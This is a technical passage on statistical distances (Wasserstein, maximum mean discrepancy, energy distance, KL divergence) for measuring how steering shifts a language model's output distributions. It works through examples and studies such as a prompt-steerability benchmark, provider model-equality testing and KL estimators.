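The choice of measure may make little difference when steering mostly shifts a distribution without changing its shape. In the mortality data, the Wasserstein distance correlates at 0.958 with a measure based on total variation and at 0.936 with KL divergence, so all three would rank most pairs of countries similarly. Sauerberg attributes the agreement with the total variation measure to the similar shape of age-at-death distributions across rich countries. Distributions of trait scores vary more in shape, particularly when a model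 starts at the bottom or top of a scale.

### A benchmark of prompt steerability

The best-known use of the Wasserstein distance for steering is the benchmark by Miehling and colleagues. They define a model's steerability as how far prompts can move its profile from the starting point. Each statement in their data has a label for only one trait, so the benchmark itself compares 32 separate marginal distributions.

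The statements come from an Anthropic dataset that covers 133 traits. Each trait has 500 statements that express it and 500 that express its opposite. "It is important to be kind" expresses agreeableness, and "I am cold and aloof" expresses the opposite. Each statement has a label confidence between 0.5 and 1. Miehling and colleagues kept the 70 traits that had at least 300 statements in each direction with a confidence of 0.85 or more, then cut these to 32 to reduce computation. For each trait, they set aside 100 statements per direction for steering and 200 for testing. To test the model, they asked whether a statement was something it would say and checked whether "yes" or "no" was more probable.

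They describe each trait with a beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has parameters α and β and mean α/(α + β). If the model accepts a statement that expresses the trait, or rejects one that expresses the opposite, α increases by 2(c − 0.5), where c is the label confidence. Otherwise β increases by that amount. For example, an answer about a statement with a label confidence of 0.95 adds 0.9 to α or β.

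The width of such a distribution mostly reflects how many questions the researchers asked. Llama 3 8B's unsteered score for extraversion is 0.709, with a standard deviation of 0.065, which corresponds to α + β of about 48. Asking four times as many questions would roughly halve the standard deviation, even if the model's answers were just as mixed. The benchmark therefore compares two estimates of a rate rather than how trait scores vary across outputs.

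The steerability index measures how much closer steering brings the model to the most extreme result possible:

γ⁺ = [ W(baseline, all-positive) − W(steered, all-positive) ] / W(all-positive, all-negative)

"All-positive" is the beta distribution that would result if every answer fitted the trait, and "all-negative" is the one that would result if none did. The distance between them is the steering capacity. The index for steering away from the trait, γ⁻, replaces "all-positive" with "all-negative" in the numerator. Both indices lie between −1 and 1, and a negative value means steering moved the model the wrong way.

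At order 1 this index doesn't need the Wasserstein distance at all. Raising α and lowering β raises every quantile of a beta distribution. The all-positive distribution has the highest α and lowest β that the test allows, so it dominates both the baseline and the steered distribution, and both of these dominate the all-negative one. Each distance is therefore a difference in means:

γ⁺ = (mean steered − mean baseline) / (mean all-positive − mean all-negative)

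If the test statements are the same before and after steering, α + β is the same in all four distributions, and the starting values of α and β cancel out. γ⁺ is then the change in the share of answers that fit the trait, weighted by label confidence. If that share rises from 60% to 85%, γ⁺ is 0.25.

Miehling and colleagues don't state the order of their Wasserstein distance or how their indices combine repeated trials, but neither choice matters much. They plot averages of beta distributions over five trials. If the all-positive distribution dominates the results in every trial, the same is true of their averages, so the order-1 distances are still differences in means. At order 2, the distances only approximate those differences. With α + β at 45, extremes at 0.01 and 0.99, and a mean that rises from 0.60 to 0.85, the index is 0.255 at order 1 and about 0.254 at order 2.

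The benchmark covered six small models from the Llama 3, Granite and Phi-3 families, all from 2024 or earlier, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. Models generally moved further when given more steering statements. The more advanced models moved further with fewer statements and then levelled off. Many models were easier to steer away from a trait than towards it, and some could not be steered on certain traits. Miehling and colleagues concluded that the models had rigid built-in personas.

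Part of that asymmetry probably comes from the index. Llama 3 8B started above 0.5 on 25 of the 32 traits, which leaves less room to rise than to fall. The paper's main example of asymmetry is support for utilitarianism, on which Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.795, so γ⁺ could reach only about 0.2 and γ⁻ about 0.8. Dividing each shift by the room available in its direction would show whether the model is actually harder to steer up than down.

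*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), a later audit of open models, separates the two explanations using only mean scores. A judge scores each trait from 0 to 100. The audit calls a trait "natural" if its mean starts at 70 or more and steering adds at most 10 points, and "steerable" if its mean starts below 70 and steering adds at least 10.

### Replacing total variation with Wasserstein

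Using a different distance measure can change some results even when the rest of the analysis stays the same. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked models to answer opinion surveys as members of a particular group, such as Democrats or people from a given country. They obtained two distributions for each question. The first is the model's own probabilities for the answer options, which determine what it would answer. The second is the percentages the model writes when asked how the group would respond. The written percentages tend to be closer to the shape of real survey results, while the model's own probabilities concentrate on one or two options.

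They then mixed the two distributions using a single weight, fitted to stay close to the written percentages while keeping the model's own most likely answer ranked first. They scored a distribution by taking the share of questions on which its top answer matched the model's own and subtracting its distance from the human distribution. The main analysis measured that distance with total variation. In a second analysis, they instead used the order-1 Wasserstein distance, divided by the number of options minus one so that it runs from 0 to 1, and refitted the mixture.

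The main conclusion also held with Wasserstein distance, but the mixture scored best in fewer cases. When the prompt named the group, it scored best in 17 of 18 combinations of model and dataset with total variation and in 13 with Wasserstein. When the prompt gave examples of the group's answers, those counts were 18 and 16. In the remaining cases, the model's own probabilities scored best, by at most 0.007. Averaged over the three datasets, the mixture still scored best for all six models.

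The comparison between the two original distributions changed more. When the prompt named the group, the written percentages beat the model's own probabilities in 6 of 18 combinations under total variation and in none under Wasserstein. For GPT-4.1 on questions from American surveys, the model's own probabilities scored 0.448 and the written percentages 0.546 under total variation, while under Wasserstein they scored 0.760 and 0.667.

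Liu and colleagues explain that the model usually concentrates its probability on an option next to the most popular human answer. Total variation penalises this as heavily as choosing an option at the far end of the scale, while Wasserstein distance penalises it less because the probability has to move only one option.

The scoring rule probably contributes to the reversal too. The model's own probabilities always match its top answer, so they get full marks for consistency and lose points only through distance. The normalised Wasserstein distance is never larger than total variation on these scales, so consistency has more influence on the score. Comparing the distances alone, or rescaling them to a similar range before subtracting, would show how much of the reversal comes from taking the order of the options into account.

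The same study shows that a small Wasserstein distance to a target can be uninformative. OLMo-3.1-32B's written percentages matched opinion in Mongolia better than in all but one of 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Both the Mongolian answers and the model's percentages were spread nearly evenly over the options. The model scored 0.888 for Mongolia, where 1 is a perfect match, but giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.863.

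### The choice of scale

Changing the units of a single trait multiplies its Wasserstein distance by a constant, so the ranking of steering methods stays the same. With several traits, changing the units of one can reverse the ranking. Suppose one method raises warmth by 2 points on a five-point scale and lengthens every answer by 20 words, while another leaves warmth unchanged and adds 25 words. With length measured in words, the joint distances are about 20.1 and 25, so the second method moved the model further. Measuring length in hundreds of words changes the distances to about 2.01 and 0.25, which puts the first method ahead.

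The usual remedy is to standardise each trait by dividing its scores by a measure of their spread, which requires choosing whose spread to use. Using the unsteered model's spread, an obvious choice, exaggerates changes in traits that the model rarely shows. If 99 of 100 answers score 1 and the other scores 2, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so raising ten more answers from 1 to 2 would count as a shift of about one standard deviation.

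*Fast distance computation of multivariate distributions via nonparanormal transport* (2026) instead pools the samples from all the distributions being compared. It measures spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the scores from their median. Outliers have little effect on this measure, but it is zero whenever more than half the scores are identical, which is common with ratings from 1 to 4.

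Pooling also understates large shifts, because steering that moves a trait a long way widens the pooled spread by which the distance is divided. With two samples of equal size and the pooled standard deviation as the unit, a shift of 4 unsteered standard deviations becomes 1.79, a shift of 10 becomes 1.96, and no shift can exceed 2. Adding another steering method to the comparison also changes the distances between those already in it. A fixed outside reference avoids both problems. Chang and colleagues, for example, scaled their attributes to a large collection of texts, but the result then depends on the collection.

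Standardising doesn't correct for overlapping traits. If a table has columns for the number of words, sentences and characters, a change in length counts three times. Whitening corrects for this by transforming the scores so that, in a reference sample, all traits are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. *TAROT* (2024) whitens features when comparing training examples to stop correlated features from dominating the distance. *AdvFD* (2026), a method for training image generators, uses whitening because multiplying every feature by a constant is enough to increase the raw Fréchet distance. For steering, both tables need the same transformation, based for example on the unsteered outputs. Whitening each table by its own covariances would erase any change in the correlations between traits.

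Whitening magnifies movement in directions where the reference outputs vary little. If two standardised traits correlate at 0.9 before steering, moving them in opposite directions counts about 4.4 times as much as moving them together by the same straight-line distance. A researcher may want this, since breaking a strong link between traits is an unusual change. But independent errors by the judge also push the two scores apart, and whitening magnifies those errors just as much.

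The transformation is also hard to estimate for many traits. With 67 traits, the covariance matrix has 2,278 separate entries, and a table of 384 rows estimates the directions with little variance only roughly. Adding a small constant to the variances stabilises the calculation but makes the distance depend somewhat on the original units again. Even without this transformation, a joint Wasserstein distance needs larger samples as traits are added.

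Neither remedy determines how much each trait should matter. Standardising gives a half-standard-deviation shift in semicolon use the same weight as an equal shift in willingness to help with a crime. The problem is clearer when a table mixes scores with categories, such as whether the model refused. *Transformers for Tabular Data* (2025) warns that the Wasserstein distance carries little information if the underlying cost function doesn't reflect real differences between data points, and gives such mixtures as an example.

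Sauerberg faced the same choice when adding cause of death to age at death. The distance then needs a weight that sets how many years of difference in age at death count as much as a difference in cause, and this weight has "no natural scale". At a weight of zero, the cause doesn't count. At a very high weight, the comparison splits into a separate one for each cause. Sauerberg reports the distance at several weights, and it changes considerably between them. Researchers comparing steering methods can set their weights before seeing the results, then try other reasonable weights, as Sauerberg did, to check whether the ranking of methods holds.

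## Maximum mean discrepancy: comparing samples through a kernel

The Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart any two outputs are, which the earlier examples measured with trait scores. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead depends on how similar two outputs are. Researchers can compute that similarity from trait scores, the raw text or a choice the model made, so they can use MMD without scoring any traits.

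### Kernels and feature maps

A kernel k(x, y) takes two outputs and returns a number for their similarity. Each output x must have a list of features φ(x) such that multiplying the lists for x and y entry by entry and adding the results gives k(x, y). If each output is a single rating, the kernel xy has one feature, the rating itself, and the kernel xy + x²y² has two, the rating and its square.

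MMD is the straight-line distance between the two distributions' average features. With the kernel xy, it is the difference in means, so it is zero in the bluntness example, where steering turns 3s into an even mix of 1s and 5s. With the rating and its square as features, the averages go from (3, 9) to (3, 13), so the MMD is 4.

Nobody has to write the features down, because the squared distance depends only on average similarities:

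MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are independent outputs from the unsteered model, and y and y′ are independent outputs from the steered model. MMD is large when outputs resemble others from the same model more than they resemble outputs from the other model.

This shortcut makes it possible to use kernels with infinitely many features. The most common for trait scores is the Gaussian kernel,

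k(x, y) = exp( −d(x, y)² / (2σ²) )

where d is the straight-line distance between two scores or two rows of scores. The bandwidth σ sets how near two outputs must be to count as similar.

An MMD of zero guarantees that two distributions are equal only if the kernel is "characteristic", as Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) explain in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but a polynomial kernel of degree two is not, because it gives an MMD of zero for any two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one has heavier tails. The guarantee applies to the distributions themselves, whereas no test can reliably detect every possible difference from a fixed number of outputs.

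### Eight scores and seventy relabellings

Suppose a judge rates flattery from 1 to 5. Four outputs generated before steering score 1, 1, 2 and 2, and four generated after it score 4, 4, 5 and 5. With a bandwidth of 1, the Gaussian similarity is 1 for equal scores, 0.61 for scores one point apart, 0.14 for two points and 0.01 for three.

Each group has six pairs, two with equal scores and four with scores one point apart, so the average similarity within each group is 0.738. The average similarity over the 16 pairs between groups is 0.039. The estimate of MMD² is therefore 0.738 + 0.738 − 2 × 0.039, or about 1.40.

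This calculation leaves out each output's similarity to itself, which makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that it averages to the true value over many samples. A single estimate can be negative. For example, it would have been −0.13 if both groups had scored 1, 1, 2 and 2. Including these self-similarities would give zero in that case and never gives a negative value, but it overestimates MMD² on average, even when both samples come from the same model.

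A permutation test checks whether 1.40 could easily arise by chance. If steering had no effect, the labels "before" and "after" would be arbitrary. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight scores "before", and only the actual labelling and the one with the two labels swapped give a value as high as 1.40, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029. With three outputs on each side there are only 20 labellings, so the p-value could not fall below 0.1.

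With larger samples, researchers use a random subset of relabellings, often about 1,000. If the outputs answer a fixed set of prompts, shuffling labels within each prompt keeps the mix of prompts the same in both groups. Researchers who can sample freely from the unsteered model can instead compute the MMD between many pairs of unsteered samples, which also measures the noise floor.

### Choosing the bandwidth

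Changing the bandwidth changes the estimate for the same eight scores:

| Bandwidth | Similarity within groups | Similarity between groups | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.738 | 0.039 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.348 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.954 | 0.09 |

The p-value is 0.029 in every row.

The estimate is zero with a very small bandwidth if there are no duplicates, because only identical outputs count as similar. It also approaches zero as the bandwidth becomes very large, because all outputs then look alike. As it approaches zero, it is close to the squared difference in means divided by σ², which is 9/100 in the last row. A Gaussian kernel with a large bandwidth is still characteristic, but in practice it compares little more than the means. The bandwidth also affects how strongly MMD responds to a change in correlation.

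The usual compromise is the median rule, which sets the bandwidth σ to the median distance between outputs in the pooled sample, here 2. Gretton and colleagues use this rule but call it a heuristic, and the best way to choose σ was still an open research question when they wrote.

The median rule makes it hard to compare steering methods by MMD. The pooled sample includes the steered outputs, so a method that moves scores further also gets a wider bandwidth, and each method's MMD is on a different scale. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, which compares seven models' writing with human writing on 67 features of vocabulary and grammar. For each type of text, such as news or conversation, they compute one bandwidth from the human texts and use it for every model. They also measure the MMD between separate samples of human texts as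 a noise floor. Every model differed from human writing by more than that, and the closest model varied with the type of text. The equivalent for steering would be to compute one bandwidth from the unsteered outputs and use it for every method.

A researcher can also learn the kernel by training its features to make the MMD between the two groups large relative to the noise in its estimate. The training has to use different outputs from the test, or the kernel will pick up chance differences between the samples. A learned kernel can detect subtle changes, but training a new one for each steering method again puts each method's results on a different scale.

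### Energy distance

Energy distance avoids the choice of bandwidth by using distances directly:

energy distance = 2 × average d(x, y) − average d(x, x′) − average d(y, y′)

*Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) proves that the energy distance belongs to the MMD family, since one can build a kernel from the distances between points so that the squared MMD matches the energy distance. *Kernel k-Groups via Hartigan's Method* (2017) notes that the energy distance with straight-line distance is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

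For a single trait, energy distance is twice the area under the squared gap between the two cumulative distributions, while the order-1 Wasserstein distance is the area under the gap. In the earlier example, where steering moved 20 of 100 outputs from a score of 1 to either 2 or 5, the energy distances are 0.08 and 0.32 and the Wasserstein distances are 0.2 and 0.8. Both distances are four times as large for the move to 5. But if steering moved twice as many outputs, the Wasserstein distance would double and the energy distance would quadruple. Energy distance also depends on how the researcher scales the traits, as the joint Wasserstein distance does.

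*Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) uses an energy test to check whether rewording a question changes the distribution of a model's answers. It first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) use energy distance to study fine-tuning. They started with a model already fitted to human-written answers, then trained it on which of those answers people preferred. Its answers were then further from human answers than before, even though people had written all the training text.

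### What a kernel can compare

MMD is useful largely because the same formula and test work for rows of trait scores, text, tool choices and even graphs, given a suitable kernel. It needs only samples, so it works on models whose commercial interface doesn't provide probabilities. Computing it requires averaging kernel values over pairs of outputs, with no search for a transport plan.

MMD can also show which outputs changed. It gets its name from an equivalent definition, as the largest difference in a function's average value between the two distributions, among functions whose size the kernel limits. The function with the largest difference is called the "witness function". Its value for an output is proportional to the output's average similarity to the unsteered sample minus its average similarity to the steered one. Sorting outputs by this value puts the most characteristic examples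 of each distribution at opposite ends, where a person can read them.

*Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) uses the same function to steer a model. The method compares activations from two sets of examples and moves new activations in the direction that makes them more similar to the desired set. It uses MMD to change the model's behaviour, not to measure how far the outputs moved. Most work that applies MMD to outputs seems to compare different models or providers.

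### Checking which model a provider serves

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) is the most thorough language-model study of this kind. Companies that sell access to an open model can alter it without telling users, for instance by storing its weights at lower precision to save money (quantisation) or by adding a hidden statistical watermark to its text. The study's test for such changes compares a provider's answers with answers from the original weights, and only counts similarity between answers to the same prompt.

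Gao and colleagues tried three kernels on the text itself. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, a word or word fragment. The all-substrings kernel counts shared runs of tokens of every length. The one-hot kernel is 1 if the answers are identical and 0 otherwise. For three-word answers compared with "the cat sat", treating each word as a token, the values are:

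| Answer | Hamming | All-substrings | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| the dog sat | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| well the cat | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The simulations used sets of 25 prompts, each containing a snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages for a model to continue for up to 50 tokens. The goal was to detect quantised and watermarked versions of five reference models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. With 10 answers per prompt and a significance threshold of 0.05, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected the change in that share of trials.

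With the all-substrings and one-hot kernels, MMD is guaranteed to be positive whenever two distributions differ. The Hamming kernel lacks this guarantee, but its test usually needed the fewest samples. On the Wikipedia prompts with Llama 3 8B, the Hamming test detected the watermark in 100% of trials and two kinds of quantisation in 93% and 79%. The one-hot test detected these changes in 4 or 5% of trials, no better than chance, because long answers are almost never identical.

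In more than half of trials, the test also distinguished the original Llama 3 8B from a version fine-tuned for 42 steps on either Wikipedia text or computer code. The prompts all came from Wikipedia, so the test could detect a side effect of code training on ordinary prose.

In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a company's version of one of four Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from the original weights at both full and half precision. They flagged 11, including all four from Perplexity and all four from Amazon Bedrock. These results are more than two years old, and the services may have changed since then.

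They also used MMD to measure distances between 13 models, eight with open weights and five from OpenAI. Models from the same family tended to be close together, while models of similar size from different families did not. These distances give the endpoint results a scale. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was 0.03 from the original, about as far as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (The study uses "MMD" for the squared distance.)

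A large distance doesn't show whether a model got worse. On coding problems, a provider's version of a model could be better or worse than the original, and the distance between two versions explained about 39% of the variation in the absolute difference in their accuracy. Two versions that failed almost every problem could still be far apart, because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

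### Adding up matches leaves out correlations

The Hamming kernel adds one term for each position i in the text:

k(y, y′) = Σ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

where 1{…} is 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so putting this kernel into the formula for MMD² gives a separate MMD² for each position, all added together. At a single position, the average similarity within a distribution is the chance that two independent answers have the same token there, or Σ P(v)² over all tokens v. Between distributions it is Σ P(v)Q(v). The whole expression becomes

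MMD² = Σ over positions i, Σ over tokens v of ( Pᵢ(v) − Qᵢ(v) )²

where Pᵢ(v) and Qᵢ(v) are the shares of answers with token v at position i. Only the marginal distribution at each position appears. If steering changes which words occur together but leaves every position's marginal the same, this MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues prove the same point by listing the kernel's features.

The warmth and flattery example works the same way if each output is a row with two entries, each high or low. Steering doesn't change either entry's marginal, so the Hamming MMD is zero. The one-hot kernel compares whole rows. The shares of the four combinations go from 0.25 each to 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, so the one-hot MMD² is 4 × 0.2² = 0.16.

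The same is true of any kernel that adds a separate term for each trait. Using MMD therefore doesn't by itself make a comparison joint. The Gaussian kernel on a whole row does, because it multiplies one factor per trait, so two outputs count as similar only if they are close on every trait. Energy distance is joint if d is the straight-line distance, but if d adds up the absolute differences on each trait, the result is again a sum of separate comparisons.

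One result from the simulations fits this limitation. When the altered model ran at half instead of full precision, the other tests eventually reached full power as the samples grew, but the Hamming test's power rose only slowly. Gao and colleagues suggest that the two versions differ in ways the Hamming kernel does not capture.

### Comparing tool choices

The Hamming kernel is also very sensitive to wording. In the table above, adding "well" at the start removes every match, although most of the answer is the same. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) avoids this by ignoring the text and recording which tool a model picks for a task. Each task comes with several tools that would do it equally well, such as three email services. The standard version of the test has 20 tasks and samples each one 50 times.

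Its delta kernel is 1 if two samples have the same task and the same choice, and 0 otherwise. As in the one-hot case, MMD² becomes the sum of squared differences between choice frequencies. If a model picks the first of three tools 60% of the time before steering and 40% afterwards, and picks the second 20 percentage points more often, that task contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 before any weighting. Because MMD² is a sum over tasks, a researcher can see which tasks changed most.

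Wang and colleagues tested 36 open models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and never found a difference between a model and itself. The distances also give some evidence about fine-tuning. Three Hermes models, trained with the same chat-persona recipe from different starting models, were each closer to their own starting model than to the other two. By contrast, a Qwen3 model trained for extended reasoning was about 14 times as far from the other four Qwen3 models as they were from one another.

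In another experiment, they added system prompts to five models without changing the weights. The three prompts were a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." and a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. The Hamming test flagged 10 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt. AgentProv flagged one, in which a small Gemma model formatted its tool calls differently under the longest prompt.

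Those 10 results are false alarms for Wang and colleagues, who want to know whether a provider has swapped the model. But most of them are correct detections for someone measuring steering, because a system prompt is a way to steer and the text did change. A kernel should respond to a new opening phrase only if the researcher counts that as a change in behaviour. A delta kernel on tool choices would not detect that a model had become rude if it kept choosing the same email service.

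It would also be a poor choice for a profile of many traits, because with 67 traits rated from 1 to 4, hardly any two rows are identical. The one-hot test was weak on long answers for the same reason.

### A number without a unit

The main weakness of MMD is that its size means little unless you know the kernel. Unlike an order-1 Wasserstein distance, MMD isn't in the units of the score. Values from different kernels also can't be compared, so *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) compares kernels by the power of their tests.

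With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² also has a maximum of 2, which makes large changes hard to tell apart. In the earlier example, mild steering moves every answer from 3 to 4 and strong steering moves every answer from 3 to 5. With a bandwidth of 1, MMD² is 0.79 for mild steering and 1.73 for strong steering. With a bandwidth of 0.25, both values are almost exactly 2.

Varied outputs cause the opposite problem. If a model always gives one answer before steering and a different one afterwards, the one-hot MMD² is 2. If it spreads its answers evenly over ten options before steering and over ten others afterwards, MMD² is only 0.2, although the two distributions still have no answers in common.

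This affects *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), which measures how consistent a model's answers are when the prompt changes. Its score is 1 − MMD²/2, which is supposed to fall to 0 when none of the answers match, but an exact-match kernel would give 0.9 in the case with ten options on each side. The study also uses the unbiased estimate of MMD², which can be negative, so scores can be slightly above 1.

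A more elaborate kernel may not change the conclusions. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) compared 32 models using MMD on the embeddings of individual tokens. The distances correlated at 0.98 with those from a much simpler method that averages each model's sentence embeddings, and 28 of the 32 models had the same nearest neighbour under both methods.

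One way to give MMD a usable scale is to compare it with the MMD for a known change under the same kernel, as Gao and colleagues did with entirely different models. This works because MMD is proportional to the share of outputs that change. If steering switches 30% of outputs from one fixed distribution to another, the MMD is 0.3 times the distance between those two distributions, and MMD² is 0.09 times the square of that distance.

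Results from AgentProv follow this rule closely. Wang and colleagues mixed tool choices from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, then compared the mixture with GPT-4o alone. Their estimate of the squared distance includes self-pairs, so it was 0.75 (in units of 10⁻⁵) even when every choice came from GPT-4o. It was 6.7 when every choice came from GPT-4o mini. If the part of the estimate above the 0.75 noise floor follows the rule, the full estimate should be 4.6 with 80% of choices from GPT-4o mini and 2.2 with 50%. The measured values were 4.5 and 2.5.

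## Kullback-Leibler divergence: comparing the model's own probabilities

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same outcome, so the researcher doesn't have to decide which outputs count as similar, as they would with MMD.

### An average log ratio

For two distributions P and Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

where the sum runs over all outcomes y. This is the average log ratio of the two probabilities when the outcomes come from P. Natural logarithms give a result in nats. At 1 nat, an outcome from P is typically about 2.7 times as probable under P as under Q.

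Suppose steering raises the share of flattering replies from 50% to 90%. With the steered model as the first distribution, P, KL is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. With the unsteered model as P, it is 0.51 nats. A paper that reports KL therefore has to state which distribution comes first. KL gives most weight to things the first model does that the second rarely does, so putting the unsteered model first emphasises behaviour that steering has made rare.

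KL can also be infinite. In the earlier five-point example, each score was equally common before steering, method A turned the 1s into 2s, and method B turned them into 5s. KL(before‖after) is infinite for both methods because the steered model never produces the 1s that the unsteered model did, so the ratio divides by zero. KL(after‖before) is 0.4 × ln 2, or 0.28 nats, for both methods because KL doesn't depend on the order of the scores.

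Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with M, an equal mixture of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. In the flattery example it is 0.10. But any two distributions with no outcomes in common reach the maximum, so it is the same whether steering turns every 3 into a 4 or every 3 into a 5.

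### Output KL and trait-score KL

Papers use "KL" for two quantities. Output KL compares the distributions of whole replies, using the probabilities that the models compute. Trait-score KL compares the distributions of scores in the table, and the researcher estimates those distributions by counting. It can cover one trait or the whole profile. For the whole profile, it splits into a part from the marginals and a part from how the traits vary together.

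Zero counts are mainly a problem for trait-score KL. Suppose none of 100 replies scores 5 before steering and 10 of 100 do afterwards. The estimate of KL(after‖before) is infinite, although a larger unsteered sample might well have included a 5. Researchers usually add a small number to every count, but the result depends on that number. On a five-point scale, the top score contributes 0.25 nats if they add 1 and 0.69 nats if they add 0.01. Small samples also bias the estimate, usually upwards.

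Output KL is normally finite because a language model gives every token a nonzero probability. Sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens set their probabilities to zero, which can make the KL infinite.

### Adding up the tokens

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log ratio for the reply is a sum over tokens. This gives the chain rule:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ over positions t, average of KL( P(next token | text so far) ‖ Q(next token | text so far) )

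The average is over text that P has written up to position t. In practice, the researcher lets the steered model write a reply, runs the steered and unsteered models over that reply, compares their next-token probabilities at each position and adds up the results. If the steering is a system prompt, these are the same model with and without the prompt.

Measuring KL on text from the wrong model gives a different quantity. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured token-level KL on replies from the unsteered model and noted that this isn't the full output KL. This measurement leaves out part of the effect of steering, because a steered model's early tokens can lead it to write text that the unsteered model would rarely have produced.

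Their experiment also shows that KL can be only weakly related to how well steering achieves its purpose. They searched for vectors that would raise a reward model's score for replies of up to 512 tokens. On 100 prompts, their method reached an average reward of 9.60 with a KL of 47.5 nats. The same kind of steering with no penalty for moving away from the original model reached 9.31 with 162.2 nats, and a rival method reached 9.28 with 303.9 nats. The KL values differ more than sixfold, but the rewards, which are for the best reply found in each search, differ little compared with the variation between prompts.

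Output KL is a sum over tokens, so it tends to be larger for longer replies. If every reply ran to the full 512 tokens, 47.5 nats would be about 0.09 per token. Reporting both the total and the average per token makes studies easier to compare.

Steering changes the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into token probabilities. Entesari and colleagues show that for a weak push to the activations, the KL at one position is about half the variance of those changes, with each token weighted by its unsteered probability. Doubling a weak push therefore roughly quadruples KL, and reversing it leaves KL about the same. Two vectors of equal length can produce very different KLs, because one may mostly change the logits of tokens the model was unlikely to choose.

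### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can add up the log ratios of all possible replies, so researchers estimate output KL from a sample. The simplest estimator averages ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over replies sampled from P. It is unbiased, but it can be negative even though KL can't. In the flattery example, with P as the steered model, a flattering reply contributes 0.59 and any other reply contributes −1.61. The average is 0.37, but an estimate from a single reply is negative 10% of the time.

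The noise is largest relative to the KL when the two models are similar, because the variance of the log ratio is then about twice the KL. If the true KL is 0.01 nats, the log ratio of a single reply has a standard deviation of about 0.14.

A popular alternative, proposed by John Schulman in 2020, adds Q(y)/P(y) − 1 to each log ratio. The extra term averages zero, and the total is never negative. In the flattery example, the two kinds of reply now contribute 0.14 and 2.39, which still average 0.37. The estimate can be unreliable when some replies are far less likely under P than under Q, because these replies seldom appear in the sample but have an enormous Q(y)/P(y).

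*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) introduces a "Rao-Blackwellised" estimator that reduces the noise. It still samples replies, but at each position it replaces the log ratio of the chosen token with the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. The estimator is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is never higher than the simple average's. It requires both models' full next-token distributions at every position.

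To compare the estimators, they took a GPT-2 model that writes film reviews and fine-tuned it to write positive ones. They then generated 4,000 continuations for each of 512 review openings. The table gives the average estimate and its standard deviation, in nats:

| Estimator | 1 reply per prompt | 10 replies per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Schulman's | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
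| Rao-Blackwellised | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

Rao-Blackwellising roughly halves the variance, so about half as many replies give the same precision. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of Schulman's estimator to numerical instability. The problem was worst on neutral and negative openings, where the original model often wrote negative reviews and the fine-tuned model rarely did.

### A limit on how far any trait can move

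Output KL doesn't require researchers to draw up a list of traits, validate a judge or choose a scale. It also detects any change in the output distribution, because it is zero only if the two models give every reply the same probability.

Output KL also limits how far any trait can have moved, including traits that nobody thought to measure. The data-processing inequality states that applying the same scorer to both sets of outputs can't increase KL:

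KL(trait scores after‖before) ≤ KL(outputs after‖before)

This is because scoring merges replies. For example, all replies with a flattery score of 4 become one outcome, and merging outcomes cannot raise the average log ratio. The inequality holds for one trait or the whole profile, and for a noisy judge or a fixed rule, as long as the score depends only on the prompt and the reply.

Pinsker's inequality turns KL into a limit on probabilities:

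total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

If output KL is 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to at most 0.1. Steering then can't have changed the frequency of any trait by more than 10 percentage points, or the average rating on a scale from 1 to 4 by more than 0.3. For rare traits, the data-processing inequality gives a tighter limit. If the steered model is the first argument of the KL, a trait that appeared in 1% of replies before steering can appear in at most about 3.6% afterward, whereas Pinsker's inequality alone would allow 11%.

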